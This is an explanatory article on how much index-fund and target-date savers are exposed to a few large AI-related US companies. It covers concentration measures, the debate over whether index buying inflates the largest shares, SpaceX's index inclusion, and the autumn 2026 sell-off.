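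In the S&P 500 at the end of July, with Alphabet's two share classes combined, Nvidia's squared weight is 0.0057, Apple's 0.0050, Alphabet's 0.0034 and Microsoft's 0.0029. The squared weights of the ten largest companies add up to 0.0205. Those of the other 490 or so add only about 0.0022, because squaring shrinks small weights the most. The total is 0.0227, so N is about 44. By this measure, the index is as spread out as a fund with equal amounts in 44 companies.

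Squaring the weights makes N useful for estimating how much news about individual companies moves the fund. If each company's share price typically swings by 30 per cent a year on its own news, unrelated to the others' news, the resulting swing in the fund is typically 30 per cent divided by the square root of N. That is 1.3 per cent when N is 500 and 4.5 per cent when N is 44. Even the larger figure is modest beside the 15 per cent or so by which the whole US market tends to move in a year. On these numbers, a scandal or a failed product at one giant company is not an index saver's main risk.

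The calculation assumes that the companies' news is unrelated, which may not be true of AI companies. If the six companies in the first row of the earlier table always rose and fell together, they would behave as one holding of 27.7 per cent, and N would drop from 44 to about 12. If all 41 companies on Bianco's list did so, N would be at most 4.2. The companies do not move in perfect lockstep, so the true figure lies somewhere between these lower numbers and 44. It is lower the more of the largest companies' value is one shared bet.

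### How savers arrive in these funds

Most people in workplace plans never compare any of these funds. Lee, writing in *ProMarket*, a University of Chicago publication, traces the current system to the Pension Protection Act of 2006, which encouraged American employers to enrol workers in a 401(k) automatically. The employer deducts a set percentage of pay unless the worker opts out, and puts the money into a default investment unless the worker picks another.

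The usual default is a target-date fund, which the saver or employer chooses by expected year of retirement. The fund holds mostly shares while retirement is far off and moves into bonds as the year approaches, on a schedule called a glide path. Vanguard's funds, for instance, keep about 90 per cent in shares until some 25 years before the date, reach about 50 per cent at retirement and settle at about 30 per cent some seven years after it. Other managers hold more in shares, or keep a larger part of their shares in US companies.

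The default has a strong effect because few people leave it. Lee reports that 61 per cent of Vanguard's plans enrolled workers automatically in 2024, and 94 per cent of eligible workers in those plans took part. Across all Vanguard's plans, 84 per cent of participants held a target-date fund and 71 per cent of those held nothing else, so about 60 per cent of all participants held only a target-date fund. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that roughly two-thirds of participants at Fidelity have everything in a target-date fund.

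Lee concludes that about forty cents of every dollar paid into a target-date fund goes to the ten largest companies. Lee's estimate is roughly double the true figure for a young saver because it leaves out the fund's bonds and foreign shares.

### Four savers

A young worker's target-date fund might hold 90 per cent of its money in shares, 60 per cent of them American. If the American part tracks the S&P 500, the ten largest companies make up 39 per cent of it, so about $21 of every $100 the worker pays in goes into shares of those companies (0.90 × 0.60 × 0.39 ≈ 0.21). If the fund holds the whole US market instead, as many do, the figure is about $18.

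A saver four years from retirement may have 60 per cent in shares. With the same split between American and foreign shares, the ten companies make up 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.39, or 14 per cent, of the saver's money. After the last step of the glide path, with 30 per cent in shares, they make up 7 per cent.

Phillips (2026) worked out a similar case for Nvidia alone in *Nvidia Just Lost Nearly Half Its Value*. After the stock's fall in the autumn, a 62-year-old with $1 million in an S&P 500 fund still had about $50,000 in Nvidia. The same amount in a 2030 target-date fund would have included about $14,000 in Nvidia, compared with $18,000 by the arithmetic above. About half of the difference arises because the target-date fund holds the broader US market, where Nvidia has a slightly smaller weight. The fund also probably holds somewhat less in US stocks than the example assumes.

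British and euro-area savers often buy a single world fund that holds only shares. If 60 per cent of the fund is American, the ten companies make up 23 per cent of it (0.60 × 0.39). If it leaves out emerging markets, about 70 per cent is American and the ten companies make up 27 per cent. So a British saver in a world fund has a larger share of their money in the ten American companies than a young American in a typical default fund.

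| Saver | Part of the money in US shares | In the ten largest companies | In the six AI companies | In the 41 AI-related companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in an S&P 500 fund | 100% | 39% | 28% | 49% |
| Young, target-date fund | 54% | 21% | 15% | 26% |
| Near retirement, target-date fund | 36% | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| British or European, world fund with emerging markets | 60% | 23% | 17% | 29% |

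These figures count only American companies, but foreign shares also carry AI exposure. Capital Group's *Four charts that expose market concentration risk* reports that ten firms make up 41 per cent of the main emerging-markets index, and that three chipmakers (TSMC of Taiwan, and Samsung Electronics and SK hynix of South Korea) make up 29 per cent. Emerging markets are a little over a tenth of a world fund, so these three add about 3 percentage points to the last row. They add slightly less for the young American, who has 36 per cent of the money in foreign shares, compared with 40 per cent in the world fund.

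British savers who choose an actively managed fund for American shares mostly end up holding the same companies as those who choose an index fund. Jones counted 283 funds on sale in Britain that invest in North America, about 40 per cent of them index funds. Of the 283, 167 had Nvidia among their ten largest holdings and 174 had Microsoft.

Some of the bonds in a target-date fund also depend on AI, because the companies that build data centres now borrow heavily. According to Capital Group, six of them accounted for 4.8 per cent of a leading index of US corporate bonds in July 2026, up from 2.7 per cent a year earlier. Jared Gross of J.P. Morgan Asset Management says in Institutional Investor's *Investors Need to Go Beyond Traditional Diversification Rules* that AI has spread into kinds of assets that investors used to think of as separate. But corporate debt is only about a quarter of a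 broad US bond fund, so a default saver with 40 per cent in such a fund has less than half a cent of each dollar in these companies' bonds. Bonds also lose much less than shares when a company's prospects worsen only moderately. *AI-conscious asset allocation*, by Gross and colleagues, classes core bonds among the investments that defend against AI losses and US shares among the most exposed.

### Is concentration itself a danger?

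Index providers and index-fund managers mostly say that it is not, or not for long. Vanguard's *Market leaders change. Investing principles endure* (2026) follows the ten largest US companies of the late 1950s, which then made up about 32 per cent of the market. By December 2025 they made up 2 per cent. Over the same period the market returned about 11 per cent a year, or 7 per cent after inflation, because newer companies replaced the old leaders and anyone who owned the whole market already owned them. (The 2 per cent is slightly too low, since Vanguard followed only AT&T's parent company after the telephone monopoly broke up.)

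*In the Shadows of Giants* (Edwards and Didio, 2026), a study from S&P Dow Jones Indices, describes the same pattern from June 1965, when the S&P 500's ten largest companies made up 38 per cent of the index. Of those ten, General Motors, Sears and Kodak later went bankrupt. None of the ten largest companies of 2025 was in the index in 1965. They joined at an average weight of 0.58 per cent, or about 6 per cent for all ten, and had grown to nearly 40 per cent, so by a rough calculation they supplied a third of the market's growth. Index fund investors shared in that growth without having to pick Apple or Nvidia early.

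The same study contains the best evidence for worrying. In the ten years after June 1965, the index rose 1.17 per cent a year excluding dividends, while American consumer prices rose by more than 5 per cent a year. Someone who retired in 1965 and lived by selling shares could not wait for the recovery as a young saver could. The top ten companies' share of the index fell by 9 percentage points over those ten years. It fell by almost 10 points over the next ten, but the index rose by nearly 11 per cent a year. Falling concentration can therefore accompany poor or strong returns, depending on whether the largest companies shrink or the rest catch up.

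The record also comes from the United States, which had the most successful large stock market of the century. Capital Group points to Japan in the 1980s as another case of high concentration. Japan's Nikkei index peaked at the end of 1989 and took 34 years to pass that peak.

Another reassuring argument is that the largest companies' share of profits matches their share of the index's value. *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026) cites a J.P. Morgan chart in which the top ten have almost 40 per cent of both the S&P 500's value and its profits. Other sources show a gap. Advisorpedia's *Record Market Highs Are Masking Growing Concentration Risks in Portfolios* gives the ten 40.8 per cent of the value and just over a third of the profits, and Lee gives them 41 and 32 per cent for 2025. On Lee's figures, investors paid about 1.5 times as much for a dollar of the ten's profits as for a dollar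 of the other companies' profits. That premium is not extreme for companies growing faster than the rest.

Carlson adds that, among the markets compared, only Japan's and India's are less concentrated than America's, and that two stocks make up almost half of South Korea's. This is little comfort, since both Korean companies are chipmakers and their market's concentration comes from the same AI boom.

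### One bet or ten?

Critics say the comparison with the 1960s overlooks how varied the largest companies were then. Capital Group finds that the top ten reached 39 per cent of the S&P 500 in 1964, nearly the same as now. But they included a telephone company, a carmaker, oil companies and a computer maker, and a bad year for cars did not imply a bad year for telephones. Today Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Micron all depend on the same spending on data centres. Much of what Nvidia earns is what Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spend, so the profits that Carlson finds reassuring are part of the problem. Charles Schwab's *Equity Diversification in an Era of Concentration* calls this arrangement circular and identifies it as the source of the risk.

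Bianco has some evidence that this is already visible in prices. Over the past year, the six-month correlation between the 41 AI companies and the rest of the index turned slightly negative, meaning that the two halves tended to move in opposite directions. This suggests that the AI companies move as a group, but also that the other half of the index has worked as a hedge. Bianco's claim that the AI share exceeds every earlier peak except that of the nineteenth-century railways is less well supported, because the chart uses a broader basket for the present-day entry but not for the historical ones.

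This autumn's sell-off gave mixed evidence on how much index savers depend on AI. Nvidia's stock fell when its chief executive resigned. *Glad I've been diversified* (Ro, 2026) reports that by mid-November it was 31.9 per cent below its October high, while the S&P 500 was only 3.3 per cent below its own. A week later Nvidia had lost nearly half its value and the index was down 11.6 per cent. Nvidia itself accounted for about 4 of those percentage points, so most of the index's loss came from other companies.

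Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. Vanguard earns fees on index funds and S&P earns them by licensing the index, while Capital Group and J.P. Morgan charge for picking shares, a service that worries about indices make more attractive. They disagree less than their tone suggests. Vanguard accepts that a change in the market's largest companies may come with a sharp downturn, and Capital Group says that concentration does not predict when one will come. The evidence supports the critics' claim that today's giants share more risk than those of 1964, and the defenders' claim that holding the whole market has still been profitable over several decades. The shared risk matters more for a saver who needs the money in ten years.

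The best-known forecast based on concentration has been much too low so far. In October 2024 strategists at Goldman Sachs predicted that the S&P 500 would return about 3 per cent a year over the next decade, and gave high concentration as a main reason. The index ended 2024 close to its level when Goldman published, then rose 16.39 per cent in 2025, according to Silverblatt, in *Market Attributes*. In late November 2026, even after the autumn fall, it was about 22 per cent above its level at the end of 2024, or about 25 per cent with dividends. But 3 per cent a year compounds to 34 per cent over ten years, so the forecast would still be right if shares returned a little under 1 per cent a year for the remaining eight.

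## Do index funds push up the largest shares, and do they deepen a fall?

Research indicates that index buying has probably raised the largest companies' share prices a little, but their profits have mattered much more. Critics suspect that the growth of index funds caused the largest companies' weight in the index to grow, since both happened over the same years. If so, savers who withdrew their money in a crash could push those companies' share prices down. Fund investors have sold few shares in past falls, but index funds don't seek out underpriced shares, which leaves fewer buyers to stop a fall.

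### Why index buying might change nothing

In the earlier example, the index holds company A, worth $600 million, B, worth $300 million, and C, worth $100 million. Savers put $10 million into a fund that tracks the index. The fund spends $6 million on A, $3 million on B and $1 million on C, so it buys 1 per cent of each company. If the other shareholders will sell 1 per cent of any company for the same percentage rise in price, all three share prices rise by the same percentage and A's weight stays at 60 per cent.

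Relative prices also stay the same when savers switch from active funds to index funds, if active funds as a group hold companies in the same proportions as the index. In practice, active funds tend to hold proportionally less of the largest companies, partly because many limit how much they put into one company. Suppose active funds have 30 per cent of their money in the ten largest companies, and those companies make up 39 per cent of the index. Every $100 that switches then adds $9 to demand for the ten and takes $9 from demand for the rest. If $500 billion switched each year, the ten would attract an extra $45 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of their combined value of roughly $25 trillion. How much that raises their prices depends on how readily other investors sell.

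### The price elasticity of demand

The price elasticity of demand for shares is the percentage by which investors cut the number of shares they want to hold when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 20, a price rise of 0.05 per cent makes them sell 1 per cent of the shares. If it is 0.2, the price has to rise by 5 per cent. Buying 1 per cent of the shares therefore raises the price by 1 per cent divided by the elasticity.

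Textbook models assume that demand is very elastic, because investors sell as soon as a share's price rises above what the company's future profits justify. In such models, a sovereign wealth fund could buy 10 per cent of the US stock market and raise prices by less than 1 per cent, according to *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets* (Koijen, 2022). The textbook elasticity is even higher for a single company. *The Elasticity of Quantitative Investment* (Davis, 2023) gives an example with an elasticity of 900, in which an inflow of 10 per cent makes a share only 0.01 per cent too expensive. Davis then examined thirteen published models of the kind that quantitative investors might use and found that demand based on them was far less elastic, so professional traders using them would absorb less of other people's buying than textbook models assume.

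*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) makes a similar argument about the whole market, called the inelastic markets hypothesis. Households leave their money with institutions, many of which have rules for dividing it between shares and bonds.

Suppose one fund owns all the shares in the market, worth $80 in total, and $20 of bonds, and must keep 80 per cent of its money in shares. An outside investor buys $1 of shares from the fund and pays with $1 of bonds. The fund now has $21 of bonds, so it must hold $84 of shares. No one has more shares to sell, so the price has to rise until the fund's remaining shares are worth $84. Including the outsider's $1 of shares, the market is now worth $85, so $1 of buying has raised its value by $5, although no company's prospects have changed.

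The elasticity in this example is 0.2. When share prices rise by 1 per cent, the fund's total assets rise by 0.8 per cent, so the amount it wants to hold in shares also rises by 0.8 per cent, and it sells only 0.2 per cent of its shares. A fund that holds only shares, whether active or index, has an elasticity of zero against the market as a whole, because it stays fully invested at any price.

The effect is hard to measure in real markets because news moves both purchases and prices. Gabaix and Koijen used quarterly data for 1993 to 2018 on the holdings of different groups of US investors. To isolate buying by large groups that was unrelated to what investors in general were doing, they took the average change in demand weighted by each group's size and subtracted the unweighted average. This cancels out changes that affect every group equally and leaves those specific to the biggest groups.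 They found that a dollar invested in the stock market raised its total value by about $5, as in the example.

The result depends on the assumption that these peculiar decisions contain no news about companies, which is hard to check. Other estimates vary widely. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) uses a version of the method that allows investors to differ more, and puts the elasticity at 0.05. Taken literally, that means a dollar adds $20, which is hard to believe. In *Predictable Price Pressure*, Samuel Hartzmark and David Solomon instead studied dividend payments. Companies announce dividends weeks before they pay them, so the payment is not news, but some shareholders reinvest the cash when it arrives. The market tended to rise on days with large payments, by an amount that implied $1.50 to $2.30 of added market value for each dollar reinvested.

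*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) derives a multiplier of similar size from the way orders move prices in daily trading. By this reasoning, the effect is larger for volatile shares and smaller for those that trade heavily relative to their value. Nvidia's shares are volatile and heavily traded, so the theory gives no clear reason to expect them to have an unusual multiplier. There is good evidence that a dollar of buying adds more than a dollar to the market's value, but the figure of five is much less certain.

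For index funds, the hypothesis matters mainly when they bring new money into shares. Moving $1,000 from an active share fund to an index fund leaves total demand for shares unchanged, but automatically enrolling a worker in a target-date fund adds to demand if the worker would otherwise have left the money in a bank. Automatic enrolment may therefore have raised the prices of all shares, but that would not explain why the largest companies outgrew the others.

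### Why the largest companies might gain most

Valentin Haddad, Paul Huebner and Erik Loualiche studied individual companies in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* They used about two decades of US institutions' quarterly 13F filings to estimate how strongly each institution responded to prices, and whether it responded more strongly when the other holders of the same shares responded less. In a competitive market it should, because when index funds don't respond to prices, the remaining investors have more mispriced shares to exploit.

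Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche estimated that active investors traded harder as passive investing grew, but that this made up for only about two-thirds of the lost responsiveness to price. They concluded that demand for individual shares had become about 11 per cent less elastic, so a purchase that would once have raised a company's share price by 10 per cent would now raise it by about 11.2 per cent. These estimates depend on their model of how investors respond to one another being roughly right.

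An 11 per cent change is too small to turn a small flow into a large price rise. Many estimates put the elasticity of demand for a single company's shares at around 1. This is higher than for the whole market because an investor who finds Nvidia expensive can buy Broadcom instead. At that elasticity, the extra $45 billion a year from the earlier example raises the ten largest companies' prices by about 0.2 per cent a year relative to the rest, or about 2 per cent over a decade. By comparison, their weight in the S&P 500 roughly doubled in the decade to 2025.

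*Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, by Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng, gives a reason why the effect on the largest companies could be larger than this. An investor who thinks a small company is overpriced can bet against it and spread the risk over many similar bets. But the risk of betting against a company that makes up 7 per cent of the market is too large to spread, so fewer investors correct the price when index funds push it up. The effect is strongest for large companies that the market already overvalues, because a rising price makes existing bets against them bigger and riskier.

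Active managers can add to the rise even if they think the price is too high. Suppose a company makes up 8 per cent of a manager's benchmark index but only 4 per cent of the manager's fund, and the manager's contract limits the gap to 4 percentage points. The company's share price then rises by half while other share prices stay the same. The company is now 11.5 per cent of the index and 5.9 per cent of the fund, a gap of about 5.7 points. To get back within the limit, the manager has to buy about $1.70 of the shares for every $100 in the fund.

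Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng tested their theory on flows into funds that track the S&P 500. After large inflows, the index's biggest companies had the highest returns and the largest increases in volatility. That fits the theory, but savers also put money into index funds because these companies have been doing well, so it is hard to tell how much the inflows raised returns. In their model, prices rise even when the money comes entirely from active funds, which would not happen in the neutral case.

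### The case for a small effect

One reply is that the jump in a company's share price when it joins an index has shrunk as index funds have grown. If demand were becoming less elastic, the jump should have grown too. Tasitsiomi (2025), in *On the hidden costs of passive investing*, cites a study of companies that joined the S&P 500 between 1990 and 2002. Their shares beat the market by an average of 8.8 per cent from five days before entry to one day after it, and about 4 per cent reversed in the following month. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon, in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, put the average jump at 7.4 per cent in the 1990s and below 1 per cent in the 2010s.

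The decline has other possible causes. Traders have learned to predict which companies will join, and buy early. Many newcomers move up from an index of medium-sized companies, so funds that track that index sell while S&P 500 funds buy. The smaller jumps therefore show that traders can now supply shares for an expected purchase of modest size. They are weaker evidence about the effect of continuously buying the same ten companies.

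Tesla joined the S&P 500 in December 2020. It had not been in an index of medium-sized companies before, and it was far larger than the usual newcomer. Index funds needed to buy about $80 billion of its shares. The price rose by about 70 per cent between the announcement and the day of purchase. Enthusiasm for Tesla was already high, so buying by index funds was probably only part of the reason.

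Fund managers also point out that index funds do little of the trading. BlackRock estimated in 2017 that active managers traded $22 of shares for every $1 that index managers traded, and Vanguard has estimated that index funds account for about 1 per cent of US trading volume. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because prices depend more on who ends up with the shares, and most trading is between short-term traders who pass the same shares back and forth and hold almost nothing at the end of the day. US shares worth well over $100 trillion change hands each year, so even 1 per cent is more than $1 trillion.

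The best reply to the claim that index funds push up the largest shares is that those companies also earn the largest profits. On Lee's figures, the ten largest companies make up 41 per cent of the S&P 500, and they would still make up 32 per cent if investors paid the same price for a dollar of profit at every company. Index flows can explain only part of the other 9 points, because investors also expect the ten to grow faster than the rest. The profits could still disappoint, but then active investors would have misjudged AI too.

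The share price falls of 2022 are also hard to explain if fund flows set the largest companies' prices. Index funds took in hundreds of billions of dollars that year, yet Meta lost 64 per cent of its value and Amazon and Nvidia each lost about half. Interest rates had risen and investors expected less from technology companies, and the inflows were far too small to offset those changes.

### When a giant joins the index

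Index funds have the least choice when a very large company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO). In 2026 the index providers had to decide how soon to admit SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, with OpenAI and Anthropic expected to follow. SpaceX planned to raise $75 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to Randewich's *MSCI confirms early index inclusion rules ahead of SpaceX IPO*. The valuation was about 94 times the company's 2025 sales, and it lost $4.94 billion that year. Only about 7 per cent of its shares would be free to trade at first.

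The providers chose different rules:

| Index | Rule for a very large newcomer | SpaceX's entry |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI's global indices | After 10 trading days, under an existing rule | Around 29 June 2026 |
| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days, if among the 40 largest; new rule from 1 May 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| FTSE Russell's US and global indices | Early entry under a new rule | Eligible soon after listing |
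| S&P 500 | No change: a year's trading and a record of profit | June 2027 at the earliest |

Nasdaq changed its rules the most. It dropped its waiting period and its requirement that at least 10 per cent of a company's shares be free to trade, and it capped the weight of companies with few tradeable shares, according to Financial Investigator's *SpaceX and the new power of index mechanics* (2026). The Clark Center's *SpaceX Takes Off* reports that Nasdaq had also proposed counting unlisted shares when judging whether a company is large enough. S&P Dow Jones Indices considered a shorter wait but kept its rules. AdvisorAnalyst's *SpaceX and the Mega-IPO Problem* quotes a fund manager who observes that savers in S&P 500 funds will therefore own something different from savers in funds that track the other providers' indices.

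How much index funds must buy depends on the value of a company's tradeable shares, since most index providers count only those. At the target valuation, SpaceX's tradeable shares were worth about $120 billion. MSCI's *What the SpaceX IPO Means for Investors* (2026) describes a simulation in which SpaceX made up only 0.58 per cent of MSCI's US index with 25 per cent of its shares tradeable. With 7 per cent tradeable, the weight would be about 0.16 per cent. Funds that track MSCI's indices held about $5.79 trillion. Even if all of them tracked the US index, they would need to buy about $9 billion of SpaceX, less than 8 per cent of its tradeable shares. The real figure should be well below that, because many of these funds track other parts of the world.

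S&P's refusal mattered much more. The trade publication Investment Officer reported that roughly $24 trillion is tied to the S&P 500. At the same weight, the funds holding that money would have had to buy up to $38 billion of SpaceX shares, almost a third of those available. However, the $24 trillion includes active funds that only measure themselves against the index and could have chosen not to buy.

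The squeeze is worse when an index gives a company more weight than its tradeable shares justify. Suppose funds tracking an index own 2 per cent of each member company's tradeable shares. If the index provider counts a newcomer as having three times as many tradeable shares as it does, those funds need 6 per cent of them. The new cap matters because the Nasdaq-100 has traditionally counted all of a company's listed shares, tradeable or not.

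Index funds usually buy a share at the closing price on the day it joins the index, whatever that price is. L&G (2026), which runs such funds, calls their managers "price takers". Buying earlier would often be cheaper, but the fund would then differ from the index for a few days, and clients judge managers on how closely they follow it. Other traders know the date and buy in advance to sell to the funds at the close. Tasitsiomi modelled this as a game between one trader and one fund manager over ten trading days. A manager who waited for the close paid several per cent more than one who bought gradually. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the model assumes values for how much purchases move prices.

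An individual saver loses very little when an index fund overpays. If a world fund puts 0.1 per cent of its money into SpaceX and pays 5 per cent too much, a saver with $10,000 loses 50 cents. Index funds make larger purchases later, when early investors and employees become free to sell, because the tradeable part of the company grows and the funds have to raise their holdings to match. If every SpaceX share could trade, MSCI's simulation implies a weight of more than 2 per cent, and a saver would have over $200 of every $10,000 in a company whose price depends on profits it has not yet made.

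The University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of finance economists whether passive investors' demand would cause substantial overvaluation of SpaceX in the days after its IPO. With answers weighted by confidence, 46 per cent agreed, 29 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent were uncertain. John Campbell of Harvard expected overvaluation, but thought it would be temporary and that index demand would only amplify what other investors caused. Haoxiang Zhu of MIT disagreed because he thought investors outside index funds would still set the price. Several panellists worried more about small investors, who were due to receive about 25 per cent of the offering, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in most large IPOs.

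A large IPO also affects the companies already in the index. When SpaceX joins, funds pay for its shares by selling some of everything else they hold, including Nvidia and Microsoft. If a company sells $1 of new shares to the balanced fund in the earlier example, the fund has $19 of bonds left. It then wants only $76 of shares, so the value of the old shares falls from $80 to $75. By that arithmetic, SpaceX's $75 billion would take about $375 billion off the value of other shares, or a little over half a per cent of the S&P 500. The lasting effect should be smaller, because SpaceX spends the money and some of it returns to funds.

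*Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026) is a special feature in the European Central Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*. The bank sees a wave of large IPOs as a possible sign of late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). IPOs often surge near a market's peak and can move risk to less experienced small investors, according to Kitson's summary of the review in *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* (2026). Commentators now often compare the new listings with those of 1999, as the Irish Times reports in *Is Anthropic's $100bn IPO a warning sign for investors?* (2026).

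There is some historical evidence for the bank's view. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler found that between 1928 and 1997, US shares tended to do badly after years in which companies raised an unusually large part of their new money by selling shares. Owners prefer to sell when prices are high. With fast entry to an index, savers buy within weeks of an IPO, while S&P's rule makes them wait a year or more. But waiting can also be expensive, as when S&P 500 funds bought Tesla ten years after its IPO at many times the IPO price.

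### What fund investors do in a fall

An index fund sells shares when its investors take money out, but not when ETF holders sell to one another. Suppose investors withdraw $100 billion from S&P 500 funds and keep it in cash. The index is worth about $65 trillion, so the funds sell about 0.15 per cent of every company. Gabaix and Koijen estimate that each dollar withdrawn lowers the market's value by about five dollars, which implies a fall of about 0.8 per cent. The largest companies fall by the same percentage as the rest, unless buyers for their shares are harder to find, as Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng's theory implies.

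Withdrawals have been small compared with the falls in price. The figures below for 2008 and 2020 come from the Investment Company Institute, and those for 2022 from Morningstar, a fund research company.

| Fall | S&P 500 | What US fund investors did |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Down 38% over the year | Withdrew $234bn from share mutual funds, under 4% of their assets; added money to ETFs |
| February to March 2020 | Down 34% from peak to trough | In March, withdrew about 5% of the assets of bond mutual funds and under 1% of those of share mutual funds |
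| 2022 | Down 19% over the year | Withdrew about $930bn from active funds and added about $560bn to index funds, counting share and bond funds together |

The $234 billion that investors withdrew in 2008 was about 1.3 per cent of the value of US shares at the start of the year. Even if each dollar withdrawn lowered the market's value by five dollars, the withdrawals would explain a fall of only 6 or 7 per cent, about a sixth of the actual fall. Counting the money that went into ETFs makes the explained share smaller still.

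Active funds may push share prices down more than index funds do when their investors withdraw money. Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford studied mutual funds with heavy withdrawals and found that when several of them sold the same shares, the prices fell sharply, then recovered over the following months. An index fund spreads its sales over the whole index in proportion to market value, so it doesn't sell an unusually large part of any one company's shares.

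Retirement savers trade even less than other fund investors. Vanguard found that about 16 per cent of 401(k) members who managed their own accounts made any trade in 2008, compared with about 10 per cent in 2020 and about 6 per cent in 2022. This is partly because of automatic enrolment, under which contributions keep buying shares each payday, whatever the news, unless the member steps in.

Target-date funds also buy shares after a fall. If a fund holds $80 of shares and $20 of bonds and the shares fall by a fifth, it is left with $64 of shares and $20 of bonds. To get back to 80 per cent in shares, it sells $3.20 of bonds and buys shares with the money, a modest purchase compared with its $16 loss. Jonathan Parker, Antoinette Schoar and Yang Sun found that the growth of target-date funds had reduced return-chasing in fund flows, which should dampen swings in the market.

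Itzhak Ben-David, Francesco Franzoni and Rabih Moussawi found that US shares with higher ETF ownership had larger daily price swings, because short-term traders use ETFs to bet on the whole market and the price pressure from their trades passes to the underlying shares. Dieckelmann, Siciliano and Sowiński (2024), in *Passive investing and its impact on return co-movement, market concentration and liquidity*, note that passive investing affects euro-area investors mainly through the US shares they own, since index funds own a smaller share of euro-area markets.

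### The autumn of 2026

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that about 96 per cent of 401(k) members at Fidelity kept or raised their savings rate in the third quarter of 2026. The quarter ended on 30 September, six days before the S&P 500's record high, so the figure describes savers' habits before the fall. It also covers only contributions, and a saver can keep contributing while moving the existing balance out of shares.

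Fund investors cannot plausibly have sold enough to cause most of the fall. The index had lost 11.6 per cent by 20 November, after seven losing days in a row, the longest such run since February 2020. With a multiplier of five, meaning that each dollar withdrawn cuts the market's value by five dollars, investors would have had to withdraw roughly 2.3 per cent of the market's value, or some $1.5 trillion, in just over six weeks. Net withdrawals from US share and bond funds were about $370 billion in the whole of 2022.

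News explains these price moves better than flows into and out of index funds do. When Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, the company's shares jumped 31 per cent, adding about $950 billion to its value. The S&P 500 rose 4.7 per cent. Nvidia accounted for about 1.5 points of that, and the rest came from other companies whose prospects investors apparently thought depended on Nvidia's. Prices rose that week without a surge of retirement contributions, and the fall before it had not required a surge of withdrawals.

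Index funds could still have made the swing larger by not responding to it. When active investors decided that Nvidia was worth less, they had to find buyers, and the roughly one-third of the market that tracks an index had no reason to buy more when the price fell. Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche estimate that selling that would once have cut the share price by 40 per cent would now cut it by about 45 per cent. The difference adds to savers' losses but is a small part of the total. Investors with borrowed money and leveraged ETFs are a more likely source of sudden selling, because they have to sell as prices fall.

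None of these episodes combined a long market fall with mass job losses among today's index savers. Workers who lose their jobs stop contributing, and some have to withdraw their savings to live on, even if they would rather stay invested. The closest comparison is 2008 and 2009, when American unemployment reached 10 per cent and most retirement savers stayed invested, but index funds then held less than half their current share of the market.

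## Who loses when AI shares fall, and who does not?

Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, the companies in the S&P 500 lost about $8 trillion of market value. Rich households bore most of that loss because they own most of the shares. Retirees who were selling shares to live on lost fewer dollars but had more reason to worry. People who had already sold lost nothing, and savers who will keep buying shares for decades may gain, depending on why prices fell.

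### The autumn sell-off

The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,822.72 on 6 October (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822*, 2026). Its companies were then worth roughly $70 trillion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, 2026).

NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) traces the fall to worries that had built up for weeks. The Federal Reserve's September rate rise, its first since 2023, made borrowing for data centres more expensive. In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI and slower building. Investors also worried that Nvidia lends to, and owns shares in, some of the companies that buy its chips. On 5 November shares tied to data-centre construction collapsed, as AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes.

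Most of the index's loss came in the week that followed. On Monday 16 November the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, closed more than 10 per cent below its record, according to Reuters' *Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO* (2026). Nvidia then reported quarterly revenue above $100 billion for the first time and raised its forecast, but its shares fell. On Friday news broke that the SEC was examining the company's accounting. The S&P 500 dropped 3.7 per cent that day and finished its worst week in more than 18 months, according to Troise and Veiga's *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (2026). From the October record to that Friday, the S&P 500 fell 11.6 per cent, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9 per cent and Nvidia 47.5 per cent, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the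 AI selloff* (2026).

| Close | S&P 500 | Below the record | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,823 | 0% | Record high |
| 13 November | 7,562 | 3.3% | Day after Huang's resignation |
| 20 November | 6,910 | 11.6% | Lowest close of the sell-off |
| 23 November | about 7,235 | 7.5% | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang |
| 1 December | 7,404 | 5.4% | AI shares extend their recovery |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 6.7% | Reports of trouble at Nvidia and OpenAI |

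Huang's return won back about $3 trillion of the $8 trillion lost. Nvidia rose 31.5 per cent that day and fell 5.9 per cent the next, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners*. This left it about 35 per cent below its peak, since a stock that has nearly halved must nearly double to recover. US stocks rose further on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Three days later the index fell 1.47 per cent after reports that Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing and that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

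### How much of the fall was Nvidia?

A company's contribution to an index's loss is its starting weight multiplied by its percentage fall. In the earlier three-company example, A was 60 per cent of the index and its price halved, so it took 30 per cent off the index. The change in the whole index is the sum of these products for every company.

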